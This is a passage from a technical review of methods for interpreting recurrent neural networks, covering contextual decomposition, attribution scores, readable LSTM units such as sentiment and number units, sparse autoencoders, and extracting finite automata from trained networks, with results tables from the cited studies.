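i · g      = (i_phrase + i_rest + i_bias) · (g_phrase + g_rest + g_bias)
```

This gives six terms plus nine, or fifteen in total. A cross-term counts toward the phrase if at least one factor comes from the phrase and none comes from the rest. Five terms meet this condition, and the other ten, including the product of two biases, count toward the rest.

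Suppose the phrase is word one of the earlier example. Its contribution of 0.8 is in β_c when the network reads word two, where the forget gate is 0.9. If 0.2 of that gate value comes from the phrase, 0.6 from the bias and 0.1 from word two, the phrase keeps (0.2 + 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.64. The other 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 is retained only because word two raised the gate value, so it counts toward the rest. Under Murdoch and Szlam's additive form, word one would get the full 0.72.

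The third step splits tanh(c) into L(β_c) and L(γ_c) by the same averaging, then multiplies each by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so did not help. The procedure then moves on to the next word.

A term that involves both "not" and "good" counts toward the score for the phrase "not good", but goes to the rest when either word is scored alone. Subtracting the separate scores for "not" and "good" from the score for "not good" therefore estimates the effect of their interaction.

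### Tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues tried the method on two LSTM sentiment classifiers, one for the treebank's film reviews (87.2% accuracy) and one for Yelp reviews (95.4%). They first compared the scores for single words with the weights from logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed weight and ignores word order. If the LSTM scores are sensible, they should correlate with those weights.

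A further test used treebank reviews of mixed sentiment, in which a phrase of the opposite sentiment took up between one and two thirds of the text, such as praise for an actress before a complaint about her choices. A good method should give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. The separation score measures this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the two sets do not overlap and 0 if there is no gap in the expected direction.

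| Method | Correlation, treebank | Correlation, Yelp | Separation, treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Murdoch and Szlam, additive | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Contextual decomposition does well on single words, but not overwhelmingly, and the older additive score beats it on Yelp. Contextual decomposition has a larger advantage on phrases. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and the additive score reversed the two groups, which is why its result is 0.

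The phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, is negative as a whole, although "favorite" on its own is strongly positive, with a logistic regression weight in the 93rd percentile. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. All the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues found that, across similar cases in the Yelp data, only contextual decomposition clearly separated positive from negative words inside phrases of opposite sentiment.

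Interaction scores for negations that make a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", and for those that make it negative, such as "isn't very interesting", fell near opposite extremes of all the interaction scores in the data. The LSTM has therefore learned something more specific than that "not" is a negative word. Occlusion, the only other method in the comparison that can produce such scores, partly separated the two kinds of negation, but their scores overlapped noticeably around zero.

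I would not read the "favorite" result as proof that the other methods are wrong, however.

Deleting "favorite" might well make the phrase less negative, because "used to be" would have nothing left to reverse. In that sense, "favorite" does contribute to the negative prediction. The other methods measure the word's effect in this sentence, while the test checks whether scores match the word's sentiment on its own. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. Because logistic regression ignores the context that an LSTM uses, disagreement between them need not be an error in the explanation. The same is true of disagreement with human labels on phrases taken out of their sentences.

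### A test with known answers

Arras and colleagues built a task in which the correct score for each input is known. At each step the network receives a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. At two random positions the nonzero number is in the first slot, and everywhere else it is in the second. One set of networks learned to add the two nonzero first-slot numbers, and another learned to subtract the later one from the earlier one. An LSTM with a single cell and 17 parameters can do either almost perfectly. For subtraction, the earlier number's score should equal its value, the later number's score should equal minus its value, and all other scores should be zero.

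The team trained 50 networks for each task. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and the signal rule (the form of relevance propagation that gives gates nothing) all passed, with correlations above 0.999. Subtraction gave a different picture:

| Method | Correlation with earlier number | Correlation with later number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
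| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Signal rule | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Contextual decomposition fails on both numbers and assigns half of the relevance to inputs that don't matter. Results also varied widely between trained networks.

Addition does not depend on order, but subtraction does, so the network must track whether a number has already appeared, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suggest that these gates saturate, which would make the linearised version inaccurate. For occlusion, they suggest the cause is that every training input contained exactly two relevant numbers, so removing one creates an input unlike any in training, and the network's output for it is weak evidence about the original.

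The treatment of cross-terms may also play a part. Whether the later number counts as negative depends on the earlier one having come first, so the decisive term can involve both numbers. Contextual decomposition assigns such a term to the rest when it scores either number, so neither gets credit for it. The signal rule would assign the term to whichever number supplied the signal.

In the deletion test on film reviews described earlier, contextual decomposition did about as well as the signal rule when Arras and colleagues removed the most relevant words first. It did worse when they took misclassified sentences and removed the words that counted most against the true class. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, scores 100, the signal rule scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient times input 31.

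These results are compatible because film reviews depend much less on word order than subtraction does. In Murdoch and colleagues' experiments, a logistic regression that ignored order classified 83.2% of treebank reviews correctly, only four points below the LSTM. A method can therefore do well on sentiment while mishandling cases where order matters. Contextual decomposition is also slower than the signal rule. It needs a new pass for every word or phrase, so the computation needed to score every word grows with the square of the text's length.

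### What counts as the phrase's share

The two parts of a contextual decomposition add up almost exactly to the value being decomposed. In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) measured an average error below one part in 100,000. But they point out that this figure doesn't include errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words. Changing the words outside a phrase can alter the phrase's part, even though that part should depend only on the phrase.

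Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, traced this to the averaging step. Half of the average asks what the phrase adds when the rest of the text is already present, so the rest enters into the phrase's own account. They compared contextual decomposition with a very simple alternative, which is to feed the phrase to the network by itself and take the output as its score. On an LSTM trained on the treebank, the simple method's scores had a correlation of 0.559 with people's ratings of the phrases, against 0.473 for contextual decomposition. (On single words in a relation-extraction task, which used logistic-regression-style weights as the standard, contextual decomposition was ahead, at 0.651 to 0.577.)

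Jin and colleagues' own method replaces the ten words around the phrase with samples from a language model and averages over 20 such contexts. One version recomputes the decomposition with these samples, and another masks the phrase in each context and measures the change in output. The two versions scored 0.566 and 0.565, barely better than feeding in the phrase alone. As with the earlier tests, human ratings of isolated phrases favour methods that remove the influence of context, but explaining why the network misjudged a particular sentence may require keeping that influence.

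Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, let the researcher choose how to assign cross-terms. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject makes the verb plural, but the words in between determine when a verb is due. If every interaction between the subject and those words is credited to the rest of the sentence, the subject loses part of its real contribution. They therefore credited a phrase with any term in which it supplies the signal and other words supply the gate, following the reasoning behind the signal rule.

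They also stopped putting the bias first, because that fixes its contribution however large the other inputs are, and so inflates its share. In one analysis of simple sentences with singular subjects, they left out all interactions with the biases and checked how often the subject's part of the score still favoured the right verb. It did so 7.7% of the time with the bias first and 69.7% of the time with all orders included.

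Their main finding held after the change. They studied a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia, using sentences with another noun between subject and verb. When the subject was plural and the other noun singular, the whole network favoured the correct verb in 92.0% of cases, and the subject's contribution alone did so in 100%. When both nouns were singular, the subject's contribution did worse than the whole network, 93.0% against 99.2%. Much of the other support for the singular verb came from the network's biases. By themselves, these favoured the singular in at least 98.8% of sentences with singular subjects, and the plural in at most 7.0% of those with plural subjects. The network defaults to a singular verb unless the input favours a plural. Frequency does not explain this, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

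The model showed a similar default with pronouns. It rated "he" as more likely than "she" in only 1.2% of cases when the sentence had two unambiguously female people, but in 84.6% when it had two people in stereotypically female jobs. Both figures come from the whole network. The split between subject and biases is less certain because it depends on the decomposition, and nobody ran the network with only its subject part.

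Saphra and Lopez turned the leftover interaction into a measure of its own. For two words A and B, they compared the hidden-state part due to both with the sum of the parts due to each:

```
interdependence = ‖β_AB − (β_A + β_B)‖ / ‖β_AB‖
```

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If the words contribute independently, the result is 0. In an LSTM language model, interdependence was higher for words close together in the text. Among pairs of words equally far apart in the text, it generally fell as their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree grew. The network therefore seems to combine words partly according to grammatical structure, although any error in how the decomposition assigns credit also affects this measure.

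### Extending the additive score to GRUs

Contextual decomposition, as Murdoch and colleagues wrote it, applies only to LSTMs. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, went back to the simpler idea of following the state and discounting what the network later forgets. They write the update of the hidden state as

```
h_t = α_t · h_{t−1} + new_t
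```

where α_t is the fraction of the old state that remains. A word's score is its new content, multiplied by all the later fractions and by the class weights:

```
score_t = Σ w · (h_t − α_t · h_{t−1}) · α_{t+1} · … · α_T
```

A GRU follows this form exactly, with α = 1 − z, where z is the update gate. An LSTM follows it only roughly, because its hidden state is a gated tanh of the cell. Du and colleagues ignore the tanh and set α_t = f_t · o_t / o_{t−1}. If the output gate was nearly closed at the previous step, α_t can be far greater than 1 and so can't be a fraction. For example, it is 7.2 when f_t = 0.9, o_t = 0.8 and o_{t−1} = 0.1. The scores still add up to the class score, but they would for any α, because the intermediate terms cancel.

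Du and colleagues also give a formula for phrases. It expands to the sum of the scores of the phrase's words, so it has no separate term for their interaction. The score for "good" still includes some of its interaction with "not", because the GRU computes its new content for "good" after reading "not".

To test the scores, Du and colleagues took 142 treebank texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The fall was 0.311 for the GRU, compared with 0.301 for gradient times input and 0.213 for a version without the forgetting factors. For the LSTM it was 0.318, compared with 0.253 for integrated gradients, the best competitor. So the approximation did not spoil the LSTM results, at least on short texts. The comparison did not include contextual decomposition or relevance propagation.

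The scores also helped to explain a mistake. An LSTM was 99.97% confident that a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and "terribly" had the largest score. Du and colleagues found that the word consistently counted against a positive prediction across the data, much as "terrible" did. The network had apparently not learned that "terribly" can mean "extremely".

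### Networks that split exactly by design

All these methods have to decide how to divide a tanh, a σ or a product of gates. Foerster and colleagues avoided the first two by building a recurrent network without them. Their input-switched affine network has a separate matrix W_x and vector b_x for every possible input character x:

```
h_t = W_x h_{t−1} + b_x
```

The current character selects the matrix and vector used in the update, which is otherwise linear. The final state is therefore a sum in which each character contributes its own vector b_x, transformed by the matrices of all the characters after it. The output layer turns each term into an exact contribution to the score of every possible next character. A character's contribution does not depend on the characters before it.

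Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with the text "annual reve". The next letter could be "r", for "reverse", or "n", for "revenue". The contributions from "reve" alone make "r" more likely, but adding those from "annual" makes "n" more likely. Because contributions add, one can group characters into words, or drop all but the most recent characters, without approximation. On average, a character's contribution shrank quickly over the next ten or so characters and more slowly after that.

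Even when contributions add up exactly, assigning credit is still partly a choice. If a later character's matrix reverses the sign of an earlier character's contribution, the method still credits the reversed amount to the earlier character and gives the later one no credit for the reversal. The signal rule uses the same convention.

The network's simplicity does little harm to its predictions when the alphabet is small. On Wikipedia text with 27 characters and about 1.3 million parameters, it reached 1.58 bits per character (cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2), compared with 1.59 for an LSTM and a GRU. With 80,000 parameters, it scored 1.92, worse than the LSTM's 1.85. A linear network that used the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1, so nearly all of the network's predictive ability comes from switching matrices.

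Larger alphabets are harder to handle because every symbol needs its own matrix. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as symbols, their network reached 3.55 bits per pair and the LSTM reached 3.4 (lower is better). On a much larger collection of news text, their best network reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, and an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would require as many matrices, a problem they left for later work.

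## Relating text, single units and predictions in language models

Karpathy and colleagues looked for what individual units track across a whole text, rather than explaining single predictions. They used character-level language models trained on *War and Peace*, which is almost entirely plain English, and on the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters in their version), which is full of brackets, comments and indentation that follow strict rules.

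### Cells for line length, quotes and indentation

The technique was to pick one LSTM cell and colour every character of the text by the cell's value, tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. Some of the pictures were easy to read. One cell had a high value at the start of each line and declined a little with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and another grew stronger as the code was indented further.

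The quotation cell worked across a passage of about 230 characters. Training passed the error signal back through only 100 steps, so no signal directly connected the two ends of such a long quotation. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. This is plausible, because a rule like "keep the value until the closing mark" has no built-in length limit.

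They also recorded how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their cells could hold a value for very long. No forget gate was nearly closed most of the time, so no cell discarded its previous value at nearly every step. In the first layer, most gates stayed at intermediate values, and they could not explain why. In a GRU, the first layer seemed to make little use of its previous state.

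### Does the long memory improve predictions?

An interpretable cell shows that a network carries information over a long distance, but not how much that information improves its predictions. Karpathy and colleagues therefore compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the same preceding characters in the training text. Their largest, the 20-gram model, could use up to 20 preceding characters.

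On *War and Peace*, the best GRU had a cross-entropy of 1.077, the best LSTM 1.082 and the 20-gram model 1.195. On the Linux code, the best LSTM had 0.840 and the 20-gram model 0.889. The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes, compared with 11 megabytes for the largest recurrent networks.

These totals are weak evidence of long memory. On the novel, the n-gram models stopped improving at about seven characters of context, so the 20-gram model gained nothing from its longer context. A network could beat it only by using short contexts better. The n-gram models also filled gaps in their counts with a smoothing method designed for words, not characters.

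The results for individual characters are more convincing. On the novel, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. On the code, it did much better on brackets and whitespace. The team looked most closely at the closing brace, "}", which ends a block of code that may have begun hundreds of characters earlier. When the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the opening brace fell outside the 20-gram model's context, and the model's probability for the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance between the braces reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

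### What the network still got wrong

Karpathy and colleagues then sorted the errors of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*. They counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, which happened for 42% of the test text. They removed the errors in stages, each time taking out those that a particular improvement might fix:

| Type of error | Share of all errors |
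|---|---|
| An n-gram model with at most nine characters of context got it right | 18% |
| The word had already appeared in the recent text | 6% |
| The word was rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| The character followed a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation, and errors with no clear pattern | 30% |

The shares depend on the order in which the error types are removed, since an error can belong to several types. The errors on repeated words show information that the network failed to store. If it could not predict the name "Mary" the first time, it usually failed on the same letters the second time, even when the name reappeared only a few words later.

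The smallest LSTM, with 26 times fewer parameters, made about 44,000 more errors. A short n-gram model could have avoided about 36,000 of them. Most of the benefit of a larger network therefore came from better use of the last few characters rather than from the kind of long memory that the readable cells show.

### Searching through many units

Looking at coloured text for one cell at a time is slow and favours cells with eye-catching patterns. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented LSTMVis, an interactive tool that starts from a phrase the user selects. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.3, and the tool finds all the units that stay above it throughout the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase. The tool then searches the whole dataset for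 other passages where many of the same units are above the threshold, and displays the 50 best matches along with labels such as parts of speech.

They first tried it on an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew what the network had to track. Selecting a passage at the fourth level of nesting showed several units that were active at that level. They then tried it on an LSTM trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although they began with different words. Selecting the start of a verb phrase mostly returned verb phrases.

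A few good matches could be luck, so Strobelt and colleagues checked the result outside the tool. They took the on-off pattern of units for every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and projected the patterns into two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups, which showed that the network had learned the distinction without grammatical labels. The evidence came from sets of units, because single interpretable units were rare in their text models, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were more common in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit could stay on through an entire chord progression.

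RNNVis, which Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced, summarises what each unit does over a whole dataset. It measures how much a word changes a unit on average:

```
response of unit i to word w = average of (c_t − c_{t−1}) for unit i,
                               over every position t where w occurs
```

RNNVis uses the same change in the cell state c as Murdoch and Szlam's cell-difference score, but averages it over many texts. (For a GRU, it uses h instead of c.) This gives a table with a row for every word and a column for every unit. RNNVis then co-clusters the table, grouping its rows and columns at the same time, so that each group of units appears next to the words that change it most. In one LSTM language model, prepositions such as "with" and "for" fell into one group of words, and "would", "could" and "should"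 into another.

An average can hide what a unit does. If a text uses the same mark to open and close quotations, a cell that rises by 1 at each opening mark and falls by 1 at each closing mark has an average response to the mark of zero, although it tracks quotations perfectly. RNNVis therefore also displays the changes within a chosen sentence. In a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, for example, "though" had a stronger negative effect in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves reversed.

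The tool also helped to find a fault in that GRU. The tool's display of negative words left out obvious ones such as "bad" and "worst", even though the training reviews contained them. Ming and colleagues checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The diagnosis did not depend on any single unit having a clear meaning, which suited this network because they found that almost every word changes almost every unit.

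### Which earlier text a prediction depends on

In *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, Madsen (2019) objected to using pictures of single cells to compare how well networks remember, because what a cell displays depends on the feature it tracks. He instead measured *connectivity*, the size of the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to each earlier character. This is much like the gradient saliency used on sentiment classifiers.

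He applied it to networks that predict the whole word a user is typing. A GRU and an LSTM had almost the same overall accuracy, 52.01% and 51.40%, but seemed to reach it differently. When the word "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU suggested it after one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four. Averaged over the test data, the GRU did better when few letters had been typed and it had to rely on context, and the LSTM did better once more letters were available.

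The accuracy figures support this comparison better than the gradients do. A network can depend on words that have hardly any gradient, as the sentence about hating the movie showed. Conversely, when the LSTM predicted "schools" from its first letter, the gradients connected its prediction to nearly the whole sentence, but its suggestions were far off. Madsen warned that the difference between the two networks probably depends on their settings and the task.

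A more direct method is to change the earlier text and measure how much worse the predictions get. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with a three-layer LSTM that predicts whole words, using newspaper text (the Penn Treebank) and Wikipedia articles.

First they cut off all but the most recent words. Perplexity came within 1% of its value with unlimited context once the network had about 150 words of the newspaper text, or 250 of Wikipedia. For predicting words like "the", only the last ten or so words mattered, while predictions of rare words improved with more than 200.

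Shuffling a stretch of 20 words made a large difference to the network's predictions if the stretch came immediately before the predicted word, but very little if it was more than 20 words back. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect, but replacing those words with random text made predictions worse. The network evidently used the identity of distant words but not their order.

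The kind of word removed also mattered. On the newspaper text, removing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65%, while removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Removing all the other words, such as prepositions, raised it by about 15%.

Finally, Khandelwal and colleagues looked at words that had already occurred in the text, and compared two changes. The figures are increases in perplexity on the newspaper text:

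| Change | Words that occurred in the last 50 words | Words that occurred only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all text more than 50 words back | 3.5% | 12% |
| Remove only the earlier occurrences of the word | 9% | 2% |

When a word had appeared recently, its earlier occurrence helped the network predict it, so the network seemed to be copying the word. When the word had last appeared much earlier, the general subject of the text helped more. Karpathy's character-level LSTM had failed to use a recent "Mary", but it was a different kind of model, and Khandelwal's team measured average effects instead of collecting failures.

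As with occlusion, part of each increase may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Perplexity rose by 25% when Khandelwal and colleagues allowed only 13 words of context. In an earlier study by Ciprian Chelba and colleagues, an LSTM trained with such a short context was only about 8% worse than an unrestricted one.

### The sentiment unit

None of these experiments removed a readable unit to test whether the network's predictions depended on it. The best-known candidate comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, usually one character in English. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's final cell state. A threshold on one unit alone classified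 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that this one unit held almost everything the network had stored about sentiment. But the figures would look the same if other units held copies of that information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) checked for such copies by training new classifiers without the unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

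| Units given to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy hardly changed, and on the treebank it rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better than the sentiment unit alone. So the network stores plenty of information about sentiment in other units.

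They also found that the final state gives too much weight to the end of a text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each treebank sentence, accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole sentence was unaffected. On the much longer IMDb reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%.

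However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so their result does not show whether the language model needs the unit to predict text. Radford and colleagues had come closer to testing that by fixing the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews turned positive or negative accordingly, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences. The unit can therefore influence what the network writes, even if other units carry the same information. Radford's team showed random samples but did not measure how often the method worked.

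### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) provide stronger evidence in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied the same Wikipedia language model as Jumelet and colleagues, with two layers of 650 units, and used the same kind of sentence, such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still favoured the correct verb.

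Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance (50%) in the hard cases, where the two nouns differ in number. Unit 988 mattered for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones:

| Subject and noun before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural ("boy near the cars") | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| Plural, singular ("boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
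| Both singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Both plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means that accuracy fell by less than ten points. Removing either unit 776 or unit 988 also caused little change in simple sentences like "the boy greets the guy". On a set of natural sentences from earlier research, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so the team might have missed unit 988 without the specially constructed sentences.

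The two units do this through their gates. At a singular subject, unit 988's input gate opens and the network writes a strongly negative value into the cell. The input gate then largely closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored value before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The weights from both units to the output layer separate singular verb forms from plural ones, which is consistent with the units helping to choose between them.

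The network still handles simple sentences without these units because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that do so over short distances. These ten switch to the number of each new noun, so they encode the number of "boy" only until the network reads "cars". Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simple sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

Another unit, 1150, probably controls when the number units hold a value and when they replace it. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the number units' forget gates are exceptionally positive, 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average, and its connections to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep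 their values and block new ones.

The evidence for unit 1150 is less complete than for the number units. Removing a group of syntax-related units that included it reduced accuracy on most of the hard sentences. But when units were removed one at a time, only the loss of either number unit consistently reduced accuracy to chance, so the network can partly compensate for the loss of unit 1150. The team reproduced its key findings in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

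### Readable units and important units

These results leave two objections to studying single units. Most units have no clear meaning, as Strobelt's and Ming's teams found, so a few striking examples reveal little about the rest of the network. And a unit that people can interpret may be unnecessary to the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews studies on both sides. In one, removing units that respond to particular linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. In others, selective units were largely unnecessary. The review also notes that no such test can show whether the network would have done worse had it never developed the unit, because the test removes the unit from a network that learned to work with it.

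One way to avoid the first objection is to choose units without looking for meaning. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) proposes searching for units whose activity correlates between separately trained networks, assuming that what several networks learn independently is likely to matter.

The second objection partly depends on what one removes. If ten units carry the same information, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the network relies on that information. In that case, it is better to remove a *direction*, a weighted combination of many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a non-recurrent layer of a language model. Removing a single unit that distinguishes words like "the" from nouns and verbs had almost no effect on predictions, but removing the corresponding direction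 from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Sentiment appears to be represented similarly in newer models. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures it, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour.

Researchers now often look for such directions with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of patterns and rebuild each state from only a few of them, in the hope that each pattern will have one clear meaning. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapted the method to recurrent layers that store the past in a matrix. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer of Qwen3.5, each token adds a small matrix to the state, so the dictionary entries are matrices of the same form. One entry was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another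 on parts of newly introduced names.

Young tested whether an entry can substitute for the model's own update by replacing single updates with the most active entry and comparing the model's output with its normal output. In a small Qwen3.5 model, replacing the update kept the output closer to normal than deleting it at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested. For Mamba-2 the figure was 88.1%. Deletion is a weak baseline, yet replacement did better only 48% of the time in a larger Qwen3.5 model and 45% of the time in RWKV-7.

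For some entries, erasing the entry wherever it was active typically lowered the probability of the word it affected most by about 11%. But in one part of the model, deleting every update where at least one of the 222 entries most similar to real updates was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared in nearly the same form, even though the language model had not changed. A readable entry may therefore reflect only one of many possible ways to divide up the same state.

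## Extracting rules and finite automata

A label on a unit or a dictionary entry describes only one part of a network. Rule extraction is meant to describe the whole network. Researchers can test the extracted rules by running them and the network on the same inputs and counting how often the outputs match.

### Phrase lists

Murdoch and Szlam used their word scores to turn LSTM sentiment classifiers into ranked lists of phrases. A phrase's score for a class is the product of its words' scores. They averaged this product over every occurrence of the phrase in a collection of texts and compared the two classes:

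```
S_positive = average score for "positive" / average score for "negative"
S_negative = 1 / S_positive
```

The larger of the two ratios determines the phrase's rank and class. If a phrase averages 3 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", it is a positive phrase with a strength of 3 / 0.5 = 6. Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so the search covered only runs of consecutive words that each scored above 1.1 for some class.

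The program classifies a new text using only the first phrase on the list that appears in the text. Highly ranked phrases included "hidden gem" and "worst customer service ever" for Yelp reviews, and "riveting documentary" and "fart jokes" for film reviews.

Murdoch and Szlam adapted the method to WikiMovies, a collection of over 100,000 questions about films, paired with Wikipedia articles. Each pattern ends in a placeholder for the answer, such as "written by" followed by a name, and the program returns the text that fills the placeholder in the highest-ranked matching pattern. The table gives accuracy on all three tasks.

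| Classifier | Yelp | Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Phrase list from additive scores | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Phrase list from cell-difference scores | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Phrase list from gradient scores | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

The additive score, which discounts what the network later forgets, gave the best list on two of the three tasks. On WikiMovies, the results depended on the type of question. On questions about who directed a film, the additive list was right 86% of the time and the LSTM 88%, but on questions about descriptive tags the figures were 44% and 58%.

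The phrase list fails when the rest of the text changes what a phrase means. It misclassified two examples that the LSTM classified correctly. It counted "gets the job done" as positive in a review that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental", and it classified a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as negative because of the last word.

These accuracies measure how often each classifier was correct, not how often the two agreed. On Yelp, the LSTM misclassified about 4.7% of reviews and the additive list about 13.5%. With only two classes, they must have agreed on between 81.8% and 91.2% of reviews, depending on how far their errors overlapped.

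### Automata from clustered states

Unlike a phrase list, a finite automaton can keep track of what came earlier in the text, because each symbol can move it to a different state. Each state has its own output. For example, two states are enough to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity. Each 1 switches the automaton to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

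In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from trained networks by clustering. They ran a network on many strings, grouped similar state vectors together and treated each group as one state of an automaton. Suppose a parity network with two hidden units produces these vectors:

| String read so far | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (0, 0) | even |
| 0 | (0.1, 0.9) | even |
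| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | odd |
| 00 | (0.1, 0.8) | even |
| 01 | (0.9, 0.2) | odd |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.1) | odd |
| 11 | (0.2, 0.9) | even |

The vectors form three groups: the start, group A near (0.1, 0.9) and group B near (0.9, 0.1). The next step is to record the transitions. From A or B, reading a 0 leads back to the same group, as the move from "0" to "00" shows for A, and reading a 1 leads to the other group.

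The start state has the same output as A, and each symbol leads to the same group from either one. No further input could distinguish them, so merging them leaves the two-state parity machine.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed this process during training. They trained a plain recurrent network with 100 units on the parity of all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained. From then on, the network gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols, the longest they tried.

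The final automaton still had far more than two states, but merging the redundant ones produced exactly the parity machine. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers during training by continuity. If two nearby state vectors require the same outputs from then on, moving them together is sometimes the fastest way to reduce the error. These mergers happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of length 100.

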